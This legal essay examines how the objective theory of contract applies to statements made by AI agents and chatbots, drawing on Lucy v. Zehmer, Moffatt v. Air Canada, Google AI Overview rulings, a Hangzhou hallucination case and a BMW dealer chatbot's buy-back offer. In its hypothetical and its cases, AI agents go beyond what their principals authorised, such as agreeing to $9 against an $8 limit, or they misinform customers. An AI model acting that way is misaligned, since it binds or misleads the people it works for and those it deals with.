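# Reading an AI agent's commitments by what a reasonable counterparty would understand

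## How contract law decides what a statement means

A contract is an agreement that courts will enforce. Judges in England, the United States and other common law countries mostly decide whether someone has agreed to something, and to what, by asking what that person's words and conduct would convey to a reasonable person receiving them. The speaker's private intention counts for much less. Lawyers call this the objective theory of contract. It grew out of disputes between people who joked, misspoke or changed their minds. AI agents, which are AI systems that send messages or take actions for someone, now write statements like the ones in those disputes. For example, OpenAI's Dots assistants can send emails and make purchases through accounts that users open to them, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*.

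### One email, three questions

Suppose a small manufacturer needs 1,000 steel brackets, and a supplier has quoted $9 each. The purchasing manager intends to pay $8 and tells the firm's AI agent so, but the agent emails the supplier "agreed, 1,000 units at $9", and the supplier starts cutting steel. The next morning the manager reads the thread and objects that the firm never agreed to that price. The firm is both the principal (the party the agent acts for) and the deployer (the party that put the agent to use and instructed it). The supplier is the counterparty. Their dispute raises three questions that are easy to confuse: whose statement the email is, whether there is a contract, and what its terms mean.

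Lawyers use the term attribution for the question of whose statement it is. Holder and McDonald (2026), in *The impact of agentic AI on English contract law*, explain that English law gives AI systems no legal personality, so a contract made through one binds whoever deployed it, much as it would if an employee had written the email. An employee can commit the firm with actual authority, which is what the firm allowed, or with apparent authority, which rests on what the firm led the other side reasonably to believe. The manager allowed only $8, but if the firm had let the agent settle a dozen earlier orders with this supplier at whatever price it reached, apparent authority might well extend to $9. Most American states also have statutes that treat a machine's acts as its user's. A firm can also adopt an unauthorised deal after the fact. The contracts professor Hoffman, in *Agentic...Zombies?*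 (2026), points out that under the ordinary doctrine of ratification, a principal who knowingly takes the benefit of such a deal also accepts its terms, including terms she never saw. Using the brackets and paying the invoice could be enough to ratify the deal.

Formation concerns whether a contract exists at all. If the agent had written "we could probably live with $9", the statement would still be attributable to the firm, but a reasonable supplier would understand that the buyer was still considering the price and would wait for an order. Interpretation concerns what the terms require. If the supplier sells brackets in boxes of ten and prices them by the box, "units at $9" could mean $9 per bracket or $9 per box, and the parties could disagree about which, even if both want the deal.

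A court interprets the parties' words both to decide whether a contract exists and to decide what it requires, according to a comment to section 200 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts. The Restatement is an influential American summary of the case law, and Open Casebook's *Interpretation* reproduces the comment. The rules for the two questions differ slightly, since section 201 gives more weight to the parties' actual understandings once there is a contract to interpret.

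### The objective theory

The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. gave the best-known American statement of the theory in *The Path of the Law* (1897), where he argued that a contract depends on "the agreement of two sets of external signs" and not on two minds sharing one intention. His example was a written contract to deliver a lecture that mentions no date. One party thinks it means within a week, the other thinks it means whenever he is ready, and the court reads it as within a reasonable time. The contract then binds both parties to something neither meant. Holmes added that when acceptance is by letter, the contract exists once the letter arrives, even if a third person snatches it away before the recipient can read it. This point fits automated correspondence rather well.

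English judges had reached a similar rule a generation earlier in *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a dispute over oats. The buyer believed he was buying old oats, and the seller knew they were new but kept quiet. The court explained that mere silence about a fact one has no duty to disclose generally does not undo a contract. Mr Justice Blackburn then set out the test that English lawyers still cite. If a man behaves so that a reasonable man would believe he was assenting to the other party's terms, and the other party "upon that belief" enters into the contract, he is bound as if he had intended to agree to those terms, whatever his real intention. In *RTS Flexible Systems Ltd v Molkerei Alois Muller Gmbh and Company Kg* (2010), the UK Supreme Court restated the general principle that whether there is a contract, and on what terms, depends on what the parties communicated by words or conduct and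 not on their states of mind.

Unlike Holmes's formula, Blackburn's requires the other side to have actually held the belief and acted on it. The same condition appears in *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), the Supreme Court of Appeals of Virginia case from which most American law students learn the theory.

On the Saturday before Christmas 1952, W. O. Lucy walked into A. H. Zehmer's restaurant with a partly filled bottle of whiskey and bet him that he would not take $50,000 for his farm of about 470 acres. Zehmer had paid $11,000 for it. They drank and argued for more than half an hour, largely about whether Lucy really had the money. Zehmer then wrote on the back of a restaurant check that he agreed to sell. Lucy wanted Mrs Zehmer to sign too, so Zehmer tore up the check and wrote a new version with "We" instead of "I". She balked at first, but signed after her husband whispered to her, out of Lucy's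 hearing, that it was a joke. Lucy put the paper in his pocket and offered $5 to seal the bargain. Zehmer refused the money and, by his own account, told Lucy then that it was the liquor talking and he was not going to sell.

The trial court dismissed Lucy's suit. The higher court reversed and ordered the Zehmers to hand over the farm. It thought the evidence showed a serious sale: the long discussion, the redrafting, a clause letting the buyer check the title, and Lucy leaving with the document without anyone asking for it back. But it added that the result would be the same if Zehmer had been joking, because Lucy "actually" believed the deal was serious and "was warranted in believing" it. The test therefore covers both what Lucy himself believed and what a reasonable person in his place could believe. To decide what Lucy believed, the judges looked at what he did next. The following day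 he arranged for his brother to put up half the money, and on the Monday he hired a lawyer to examine the title.

Hoffman insists that this two-part test is the law and that Holmes's purely external version is not. He also teaches the case with some suspicion of Lucy, who brought liquor and a witness, hurried to formalize the deal the next day, and tried to press $5 on a man who had supposedly already sold. This behavior may suggest that Lucy himself doubted the deal, though Hoffman concedes that each of these facts can also support the opposite conclusion.

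Zehmer's whisper is the detail that matters most for AI agents. He stated his real intention at the time, to someone who could later testify to it, but this made no difference because Lucy could not hear him. The manager's instruction to pay $8 is in much the same position. It is genuine and predates the dispute, but the supplier had no means of seeing it.

In *Contract as Agreement* (2007), Solan, a law professor who also worked on language, drew up a table that shows more clearly how much the recipient's own belief matters. It covers all eight combinations of three yes-or-no facts.

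| Would a reasonable person infer a promise? | Did the speaker intend one? | Did the recipient believe there was one? | Does it bind the speaker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| No | No | Yes | No |
| No | No | No | No |

Whether a statement binds depends on more than how it looks to an outsider. The statements in the top four rows all look like promises, but two of them do not bind because the recipient did not believe a promise was being made. One of the bottom four binds even though it does not look like a promise, because both parties meant one and understood each other. Solan quotes a federal judge's example in which two firms may use the name of a tractor to mean 500 railway cars of watermelons, so long as both share the code. He concludes that courts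 mainly aim to enforce real agreements. Some scholars go further and treat the whole objective theory as only a rule of evidence.

The email about the brackets belongs in the row where a reasonable person would see a promise, the speaker did not intend one and the recipient believed there was one. *Lucy* (on Zehmer's version of events) belongs there too, as does *Embry*, a 1907 Missouri case that Solan discusses at length. Embry ran the sample department of a dry goods company and threatened to quit in the busy season unless he got another one-year contract. His boss replied "Go ahead, you're all right" and told him not to worry. The boss later testified that he never meant this as a commitment. The appeal court held that his inner intention could not prevent a contract if his words were enough to make one. A polite AI agent tends to give the same sort of conversational reassurance.

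In a passage that Solan quotes, the contract theorist Randy Barnett argues for holding speakers to words they did not mean, because otherwise every promisor would have the option of keeping or escaping the deal. If the price of brackets rose to $12, the manufacturer could keep quiet about its instruction and demand delivery at $9. If the price fell to $6, it could produce the instruction and walk away. The supplier cannot see the manufacturer's private intentions, so it would never know whether it had a deal.

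That argument is good, but it does not settle how much the firm should pay. Solan thinks the usual measure of damages, which gives the recipient the full value of the bargain, may be too generous when someone commits himself by accident and notices before the other side has significantly relied on the commitment. On his view, a manager who caught the error within five minutes might owe the supplier little or nothing, but would owe much more if he caught it after the steel was cut.

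### What the reasonable reader knows

The reasonable person of the theory is someone in the recipient's position who knows the context of the statement. Article 8 of the United Nations convention on international sales of goods sets out the rule, and UNCITRAL (2004), the UN's trade law commission, compiled a digest of decisions on it. A party's statement carries the meaning that the party intended if the other side "knew or could not have been unaware" of that intent. Otherwise, it means what someone reasonable and "of the same kind as the other party" would have taken it to mean in the same circumstances. Those circumstances include the negotiations, the practices the parties have established with each other, trade usage and the parties' later conduct. A party who claims that the other side knew its intent has to prove it.

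The theory reads a statement from the recipient's position because people cannot see each other's intentions and need to rely on appearances. A recipient who knows that the appearance is false has no such need. The Virginia court included this exception in *Lucy v. Zehmer* too, saying that a speaker's undisclosed meaning matters when the other party knows of it. Similarly, a party who knows what terms the other means to put forward cannot hold him to different ones, according to a 2011 Court of Appeal judgment that appears in vLex's entry on *Smith v Hughes*.

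The price of the brackets therefore depends on what the supplier knew. If it knew nothing of the $8, the price is $9. If the manager had telephoned an hour earlier to warn that the agent might get the price wrong and that $8 was final, the supplier could hardly insist on $9. Cases in between are harder. A supplier who heard on Monday that "$8 is our limit" may reasonably read "agreed at $9" on Thursday as the buyer giving way, since buyers often bluff about their limits. The test is whether the supplier knew, or should have known, that the $9 was an error, which lawyers call a unilateral mistake because only one side made it. Knowing that an AI agent wrote the email is also part of the recipient's circumstances, though how far it should change a reasonable reading is unsettled.

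Context can even correct a figure that is wrong on its face. In the House of Lords' *Mannai Investment Company Ltd v Eagle Star Life Assurance Company Ltd* (1997), a tenant had one chance to end its ten-year lease, by a notice expiring on 13 January 1995, but the tenant wrote 12 January. Rents had fallen and the landlord wanted to keep its tenant, so it argued that the notice was void. Lord Goff agreed because the tenant had not given the notice the lease required, and he considered it irrelevant that the landlord could see the mistake. The majority upheld the notice. According to isurv's *Mannai* case summary, the mistake was immaterial because the notice was clear enough to a reasonable recipient. By the same reasoning, if the supplier had quoted $8 and the agent had answered "agreed, 1,000 units at $9", a sensible supplier would take "agreed" to refer to the $8 quote and suspect a typing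 error.

Lord Hoffmann, in the majority, said this approach had a limit. If the lease had required notice on blue paper, a notice on pink paper would have been invalid, however plain its meaning. Similarly, if under its terms the supplier accepts orders only through its web portal, the agent's email could be perfectly clear and still not count as an order.

### Four versions of the theory

Courts that say they apply the objective theory do not always look at the same evidence. In *The Objective Theories of Contract and the Role of Fault* (2026), George Cohen argues that contract law uses four objective theories, each dominant in different doctrines and based on a different idea of who was at fault.

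He calls the traditional one objective as manifested. It is based on what the promisor's words and conduct conveyed to the promisee, as the promisee reasonably understood them, and it governs offer and acceptance. For the brackets, the relevant evidence includes the whole email thread and any earlier orders the supplier had seen, but not the manager's hidden instruction. Fault here is comparative, so although the firm let its agent send a misleading message, it also matters whether the supplier responded to it sensibly.

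Objective as evidentiary is wider because it admits all evidence of what a party intended except the parties' own testimony. Cohen finds it mostly in defences such as unilateral mistake and duress. The logged instruction to pay $8 would be admitted, along with the agent's settings and perhaps the market price that day, but the manager's recollection would not. This version is meant to identify a promisee who exploits the other side's error, and it also lets the promisor show that it was not at fault. The logged instruction would therefore prove that the firm meant $8, but would not by itself prove that the supplier took advantage.

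Under the "objective as written" approach, the document is the best evidence of intent. One example is the rule that keeps earlier conversations from contradicting a final written contract. A court would probably look no further than "1,000 units at $9" unless a signed purchase order gave another figure. Each side has a duty to write down what it wants and to read what the other side writes. The manager who did not check the outgoing mail failed in these duties, as would a supplier who ignored a written price limit in an earlier message.

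The last sense, objective as average, measures the parties against an outside standard such as trade usage. Cohen also finds it in the rules on implied warranties and standardised terms. It would settle whether a "unit" of brackets normally means one bracket or a box, and who normally pays for freight. The party at fault is the one who later claims an unusual private understanding, or who never bothered to learn what is usual in the trade.

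On the bare facts, three of the four versions give $9, and the evidentiary one reveals the $8. The choice among them matters more for AI agents than it did for Zehmer, because an agent's principal usually leaves a written record of what it wanted, and the counterparty usually cannot see that record.

### Whose meaning an AI agent's words carry

Zehmer wrote his own words, so the court had only one person's intention to compare with what he appeared to mean. But nobody at the manufacturer wrote the email that said "agreed, 1,000 units at $9". Holder and McDonald note that learning systems may produce results that their designers neither intended nor foresaw, and the person giving the instructions may not foresee them either. This leaves three candidates for the meaning of the email.

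One meaning of a statement is its manifest meaning, which is what it would convey to a reasonable person in the supplier's position, knowing what the supplier knew. The supplier has nothing else to rely on and may already have shipped. Hoffman adds that if "my agent did it, not me" worked as a defence, firms would deploy agents more aggressively and disclaim responsibility for more of what the agents do.

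Another is what the user or deployer intended, which in this example is the manager's $8. Solan remarks that no one speaks of the freedom to be bound by something one did not intend, and the firm clearly chose $8. The old concern about self-serving testimony is also weaker when the log contains an instruction timestamped before the dispute began.

The remaining candidate is what the developer, the company that built and trained the underlying model, designed the agent to say or to be able to agree to. That training may have affected how readily the model writes "agreed" when a quote and an instruction conflict more than one line from a purchasing manager did. If the developer built the agent never to exceed a stated limit, the $9 looks like a malfunction, similar to a vending machine dropping two cans, which doesn't make the second can a gift.

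## Air Canada's chatbot and the bereavement fare

The brackets example is invented, but a Canadian tribunal has decided a real dispute in which a company disowned what its chatbot had told a customer. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's nine-page decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), concerns a refund of a few hundred Canadian dollars.

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot answered that customers who needed to travel at once, or had "already travelled", could claim the reduced rate by submitting a refund form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". But the words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to another page of the site, where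 Air Canada stated that the policy did not cover requests made after the trip.

Moffatt also phoned the airline that day, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. There was no evidence that they discussed late applications. Moffatt then bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98 and, five days later, a ticket home for $845.38. Moffatt requested the refund on 17 November, a day before the flight home, though the tribunal did not treat the timing as significant. In February 2023, after a long exchange of emails, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. A representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed to the link, and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

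Moffatt claimed $880. Air Canada replied that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure, that the correct rule was on its website, and that its tariff (the airline's published conditions) protected it. It also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

### The five elements of the claim

Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal basis for the claim. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated it as one for negligent misrepresentation. This is a tort, a civil wrong that does not depend on the defendant having made a promise. A claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that the claimant reasonably relied on it, and that the reliance caused a loss.

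Rivers found a duty of care in the ordinary relationship between a company and its customer. The airline had more or less conceded that the statement was misleading. He held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, but his reasons were weak. He observed that the airline had not explained why its "Bereavement travel" page was "inherently more trustworthy" than its chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another. Those are good points about what a customer may reasonably believe, but they have little bearing on how carefully the airline had set up or tested the chatbot, and Rivers had no evidence on that.

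The fourth element introduces the standard of a reasonable recipient. Rivers accepted that Moffatt relied on the answer, and found the reliance reasonable because Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. The test has the same two parts as in *Lucy v. Zehmer*, but Rivers was more generous to the recipient than the Virginia judges needed to be, since Lucy could not have heard Zehmer's whisper. Moffatt could have clicked the link and read Air Canada's real policy, which was public and in writing, but Rivers did not count the failure to read it against Moffatt.

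For the last element, Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice at the full fare. Like the judges in *Lucy*, he checked this against what the person had done. Moffatt had looked into the reduced fares beforehand and had pursued the refund as the chatbot described.

Rivers's reasoning did not depend on how the chatbot worked. Air Canada provided no information about it, so he used a general description of chatbots as automated systems that respond to a person's input. The conversation took place weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the bot may well have been an older, scripted kind. The Canadian law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024) noted that there was apparently no evidence about who had designed or programmed it. Rivers thought it obvious that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from "a static page or a chatbot".

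### The "separate legal entity" defence

The case is best known for a defence that Air Canada may not have meant to raise. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Sookman (2024) reports that the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. That wording came from the tribunal member, Rivers, who wrote that the airline "in effect" suggested the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission".

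Air Canada's actual argument was broader and, if anything, stranger, because it would also have covered the employee who quoted $380 over the telephone. The airline did not explain its reasoning. Even if the chatbot had been a legal person, that by itself would not have freed Air Canada from liability. Employees are legal persons, and their employers are regularly held responsible for what they tell customers at work.

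### What a contract claim would have needed

Rivers did not decide whether Air Canada had promised a refund. To win a contract claim, Moffatt would have had to show that a reasonable customer would read the chatbot's answer as a commitment, not just information about a policy. The most natural argument is that the airline offered, through the chatbot, to refund part of the fare to any bereaved customer who bought a ticket and sent in the form within 90 days. On that argument, Moffatt accepted the offer by buying the tickets, and the airline received his payment in return for its promise.

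Customers choose tickets by their refund rules, so an airline that states such a rule to someone about to buy should expect them to rely on it. That would have been a reply if Air Canada had objected that "kindly do so within 90 days" sounds like help with a form. The chatbot also gave no figure, but this would have been a smaller difficulty. A court would have had to work out the usual bereavement fare from other evidence, such as the telephone call.

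The tariff would have been the serious obstacle to a contract claim. If it ruled out refunds after travel and also barred staff and the website from changing its terms, Moffatt would have needed an answer to both clauses. Rivers never reached this issue, because Air Canada described the tariff without filing the relevant part. But a contract claim would have had a large advantage, because Moffatt would not have had to prove carelessness. An airline that tests its chatbot thoroughly may defeat a negligence claim over a rare error, but the testing would be no defence to a claim for breach of contract.

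Damages for breach of contract would probably have been the same as damages for misrepresentation. Contract damages put the claimant where they would have been if the other side had kept its promise, so Moffatt would have ended up paying only the reduced fare. Damages for misrepresentation are based on where the claimant would have been without the false statement. With correct information, Moffatt would presumably have applied before travelling and paid the same fare.

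Rivers took a fare of $380 each way, added fixed charges and tax, and arrived at $979.48 for both flights. He subtracted this from the $1,630.36 he calculated Moffatt had paid and awarded the difference, $650.88. He refused to deduct a $200 goodwill coupon because Moffatt denied accepting it and the airline had no evidence to the contrary. With $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, the order came to $812.02. Both of his totals contain a $10 error in the airline's favour. The two tickets add up to $1,640.36, and the reduced outbound fare with charges and tax comes to $464.23, not the $474.23 he used. Correcting both errors gives a loss of $670.88.

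He calculated the damages in a way that was a little odd for a tort award, and the result was close to a contract award. He described the measure as the price paid minus the market value at the time of sale, then treated the bereavement fare as the market value, although other passengers were presumably paying full fare for similar seats.

Contract and tort damages would differ if the chatbot had invented a discount that did not exist in any form, such as a 90% refund for every customer. A contract award would be 90% of the fare. In tort, Moffatt would not have lost the chance of a cheaper Air Canada ticket, because there was none, and might recover nothing without proof that they would have stayed at home or flown with another airline.

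### How far the decision reaches

The tribunal is an online body that handles claims of up to $5,000, according to Alexander Holburn's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*. Its decisions do not bind courts in British Columbia or elsewhere. Rivers decided the case on written submissions alone. An employee represented the airline, and Lenczner Slaght could not tell whether the employee was a lawyer.

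A better-prepared defendant would have filed the tariff and probably some evidence about the chatbot's design and testing. Either could have changed the result. The principle most likely to survive a stronger defence is that statements on a company's website are the company's own, whatever software produces them. Later rulings and official statements mostly support this principle.

### Who owns the output: rulings and regulators in 2026

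The most detailed of these rulings comes from a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), and concerns reputation rather than contract. When someone typed a publisher's name into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above the search results, then answered "yes" and described subscription traps and untrustworthy business practices. It also linked the publisher to unrelated companies. One of its sources was a law firm's warning that was not about the publisher.

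Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information automatically, and so was liable only after someone alerted it to an obvious violation. The judges disagreed, concluding that a reasonable average user would see the summary as Google's own statement. The summary had its own wording, structure and advice, and made claims that none of the linked pages made. Google had introduced the AI and alone could influence its algorithms, so it had to accept the results as its own. The court issued an interim injunction against most of the statements, with fines of up to €250,000 for a breach. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) considers the theory of liability out of the ordinary, though the falsehood itself was a common kind.

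The judges interpreted the summary using a test from Germany's constitutional court that closely resembles the objective theory. Under this test, a statement means what an unbiased and reasonable audience would understand from the words and the context it could see, regardless of what the speaker intended or how the person the statement is about understood it. Google did, in a sense, rely on the lack of a human author's intention when it presented itself as a mere conduit, but that lack hurt its case when the judges weighed free speech against the publisher's reputation. They gave Google's interest less weight because an algorithm had produced the opinion and it reflected no one's conviction.

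A Berlin court reached a different result four days later. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) describes the case, in which a perfume brand objected to AI Overviews that pointed users to cheaper imitations. The court held that Google had not used the brand's trademarks in its own commercial communication, because users would see a search format, every statement had a link to a matching result, and Google does not sell perfume. Trademark law also addresses a narrower question than reputation law. SKW Schwarz therefore thinks the two rulings may be compatible, since both depended on what a reasonable user would take the text to be.

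The clearest ruling in the other direction comes from China and involved an explicit promise. A user surnamed Liang asked an AI application about a university, and it invented a campus. When he produced evidence of the error, the application promised to compensate him if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* gives the promised amount as 100,000 yuan. Liang sued for 9,999 yuan and lost in January 2026. According to Sixth Tone, the court held that an AI system has no legal status and cannot make binding declarations, and that the developer had not authorised it to make any on the company's behalf. Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* reports that neither side appealed and that Chinese courts now judge such errors by whether the provider was at fault.

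This reasoning depends on what the developer authorised, not on what the user could understand. Applied to Air Canada, it would defeat a contract claim, since the airline surely never authorised its chatbot to offer late refunds. But the Hangzhou court could have reached the same result by asking what the user could understand. Liang already had evidence that the application was wrong when it made the promise, and few people would believe that a software company was staking 100,000 yuan on a detail about a university. Moffatt, by contrast, asked an airline's chatbot about the airline's own fares and got an answer that sounded routine.

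Regulators in Britain and the United States have put responsibility on the business that deploys an AI agent. Under *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), a business is responsible for its agent's illegal acts even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The CMA compares this with responsibility for an employee. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

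In the United States, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, objected in September 2026 to humanlike language about AI agents that shields companies from liability. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan reports him saying that when "someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody asks what to do about the tool. This reasoning works well for an agent that follows instructions, but less well for Moffatt's case, because as far as anyone knows Air Canada did not tell its chatbot to offer refunds after travel. Ferguson's remarks were made at an event and are not a rule.

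In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, addressed errors that an AI makes without being instructed to. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports the taskforce's view that businesses cannot escape responsibility just because a chatbot produced the false information, while developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms that others' use of their models causes. The statement is not law, though English judges have adopted earlier ones. Freshfields adds that liability is more likely when a company presents the chatbot as speaking on its behalf, and that the negligence may lie in human decisions about design, testing and deployment. A court taking that approach would look for evidence about those decisions, which Rivers did not have.

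### Would a warning have helped the airline?

Rivers mentions no warning on Air Canada's chatbot. Many companies now display warnings such as "this assistant can make mistakes", and it is unclear how much these change what a reasonable customer understands.

The argument for the company starts from the rule that a reasonable reader knows the context. Rivers found Moffatt's reliance reasonable because nothing suggested that the chatbot was less accurate than the rest of the site, but a warning would suggest that it was. In line with this argument, the Taskforce advises organisations to make clear to users that a chatbot runs on AI and that its output may be wrong, according to Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law part 2*. The Taskforce's draft, as described in Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law*, also treated as relevant whether the chatbot "was well known to hallucinate" (produce false information).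 Even without a warning, many customers in 2026 know that chatbots do this.

The argument for the customer is that a general warning does not identify which answer is wrong. Moffatt would have had to check everything the chatbot wrote against the rest of the site, which would leave little point in asking it. In a Munich case, Google's lawyers argued that users know they must not trust AI output blindly and can follow the links. The court, LG München I, replied that the chance to disprove a statement by further research does not normally excuse whoever made it, and that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to treat it as unreliable. Customers may also rely on what call-centre employees say about fares, even though everyone knows that employees make mistakes.

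The Munich judges also noted that the summary itself contained no hint that it might be unreliable, which suggests that a warning there might have mattered. But a company's other messages count too. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement that relies on consumers' reasonable expectations of accuracy and on what companies imply about their systems' suitability, though it is mainly about AI systems that distort answers for ideological ends. If a company advertises its assistant as the quick way to get answers about refunds, the warnings in its small print protect it less.

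The customer seems to have the better argument when the warning is general and the answer is ordinary. Airlines often have rules like a 90-day refund window, and a customer could not tell from a warning that the chatbot "can make mistakes" that the airline would refuse to honour this one. But if Air Canada had put a notice beside the answer that customers must apply for bereavement fares before they travel, Moffatt would have known the actual rule and could hardly have claimed to rely on the chatbot's version.

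## Car dealers' chatbots: a mistaken offer and an offer nobody could take seriously

The tribunal in *Moffatt* did not have to decide whether a chatbot's words made a contract. A 2026 dispute at a Toronto car dealership raised that question directly, because the chatbot named a price for a particular car. The dispute ended with a call from a reporter, without a judgment, so there are only opinions on the law. CBC News, Canada's public broadcaster, reported the story that June from the customer's account and the text messages he shared, and the other press accounts draw on its report.

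### What Quinn wrote

Zack Giacomelli bought a 2021 BMW X3 from BMW Toronto in 2023. By the spring of 2026 the car was back at the dealership with serious faults. He faced a large repair bill, so he asked online whether the dealer would buy the car back. According to Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, "Quinn from BMW Toronto" texted him and confirmed how much he still owed on his loan. Quinn then offered C$27,162.79, exactly the loan balance. The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot* quotes Quinn describing the result as "no money owing, and no cash back".

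Giacomelli asked for more. The Autopian reported the figure as $28,000 and Jalopnik as $28,500. Quinn replied that this "sounds reasonable" and, according to Jalopnik, that "the team" would consider it. Quinn also proposed a time for him to come in: "Let's lock it in today at 3:30."

Moments later, a human sales consultant called to say that the offer was not valid and that Quinn was a chatbot. Edelstein (2026) reports in *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* that the dealership was willing to pay at most $20,000. After CBC contacted the dealership, it reinstated the $27,162.79 offer, which Giacomelli accepted at once. The sales manager, Scott Shadbolt, blamed a miscommunication by a human employee, which had led the chatbot to mistake the loan balance for the price the dealer would pay. He told CBC that Quinn's job was only to relay offers that people had made.

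TC Walker Lawyers' *Contracts & Artificial Intelligence* does not quite fit with the other accounts. It comes from the firm of Tanya Walker, the lawyer CBC consulted, and says that a human sales consultant sent a written quote that identified the customer and the car and was valid until 29 May 2026. Perhaps Giacomelli received both the texts and a formal quote.

### Was there a deal before the telephone rang?

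An offer is a statement of terms that a reasonable recipient would expect to bind the speaker as soon as the recipient says yes. Quinn's first figure fits that description fairly well because it was exact, concerned one identified car, and came with an explanation of what would happen to the loan. A formal quote with an expiry date would fit even better.

The dealer might object that Quinn had no authority to set prices. McDermott Will & Emery's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) answers this kind of objection, for American law, with an illustration from the Restatement in which a dog fetches beer from a shopkeeper, who bills its owner. The owner has to pay even for trips he did not authorise, because the dog is an instrument through which he makes contracts. The law firm thinks the same applies to chatbots, so whether one can commit a company depends on what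 customers reasonably understand. A reader commenting on The Autopian's story remarked that a human in Quinn's role, answering online inquiries, would have had no authority to value cars either. A funeral director selling his own car is unlikely to know that, though it may be common knowledge in the trade. Another reader noticed, in a screenshot of the texts, that Quinn had promised to have "the team review it for a value". If that message came before the price, Giacomelli had good reason to think that someone with authority had approved it.

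His request for more money is a bigger problem for him. Under a rule that goes back to the English case *Hyde v Wrench* (1840), a counter-offer rejects the offer it answers. The seller in that case asked £1,000 for his farm, the buyer offered £950, and the seller refused. The buyer then tried to accept at £1,000, but his counter-offer had already ended the seller's offer. The Court of Appeal for Ontario has endorsed a similarly strict statement, that an acceptance must "correspond precisely to the terms of the offer" and is otherwise at most a counter-offer. Under this rule, Giacomelli no longer had the $27,162.79 to fall back on, though Jalopnik assumed he did.

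The Used Car Dealers Association of Ontario takes that view in *IS AN AI CHATBOT AN OMVIC SALESPERSON?*. In its opinion, no enforceable contract existed because Giacomelli had rejected the offer by making a counteroffer and, in any case, the salesperson had promptly withdrawn the offer. The association represents dealers, but this part of its reasoning follows standard contract law.

He would have had two replies. The first is that he asked for better terms without refusing the existing ones. Courts generally treat a question such as "could you do $28,000?" as leaving the offer open. This reply depends on how he worded his message, which the press accounts only paraphrase. Jalopnik writes that he named a higher figure just to see what would happen, which sounds more like a question than a refusal, but his purpose counts only if the message showed it.

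The other reply is that Quinn renewed the first offer. In *Livingstone v. Evans* (1925), an Alberta case, a landowner asked $1,800 and the buyer answered with $1,600. The owner wired back "Cannot reduce price", which the court read as renewing the $1,800 offer. "Let's lock it in today" could have the same effect, since anyone who received it would think he had at least the first price. Even so, Giacomelli would have had to accept before the salesperson called, and no account reports that he did.

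The expiry date probably does not help the customer much. TC Walker Lawyers notes that he may argue that a quote "valid until May 29" led him to expect the dealer to keep it open. At common law, however, a person who makes an offer can usually withdraw it early unless the other side has given something in return for keeping it open. The firm thinks the timing of the withdrawal may matter more than the AI's involvement.

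### Does "sounds reasonable" mean yes?

If the counter-offer replaced the first price, the only possible contract is one at $28,000, and Quinn's reply would have to be the acceptance. Canadian courts do not require formal words of acceptance. In a Saskatchewan case, a grain buyer texted a farmer a photo of a flax contract and asked him to confirm it. The farmer replied with a thumbs-up emoji, and the trial judge held that he had accepted. Mondaq's *What's the Deal?* reports that a majority of the province's Court of Appeal affirmed the decision in December 2024.

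But the farmer was answering a request to confirm a complete document, and he had made earlier contracts with the same buyer by texting replies such as "ok" and "yup". Giacomelli had no such history with Quinn. "Sounds reasonable" is an opinion about a price, and a person can hold it while still needing someone else's approval. If Quinn also wrote that the team would consider the figure, as Jalopnik reports, then the reply was clearly not an acceptance.

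The phrase about 3:30 is harder to interpret. Walker told CBC, in Edelstein's summary, that Giacomelli could reasonably think an agreement was in place because the chatbot had arranged a meeting in those terms. People say "let's lock it in" about a deal they have already settled and only want to sign, but the words can just as easily mean that the deal would become firm at 3:30, or that Quinn wanted to fix the appointment. Coming straight after "sounds reasonable", they would have encouraged most sellers, but a careful seller would still have expected someone to confirm the number when he arrived.

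The association and CBC's lawyer therefore disagree less than the headlines suggest. In its article, Walker's own firm accepts that a court may find no binding contract if the dealer withdrew the offer before Giacomelli accepted. Based on the reported messages, the association is probably right. Oddly, though, the dealer honoured $27,162.79, the price Giacomelli had arguably turned down, rather than the $28,000 Quinn had called reasonable. One of The Autopian's readers complained about this.

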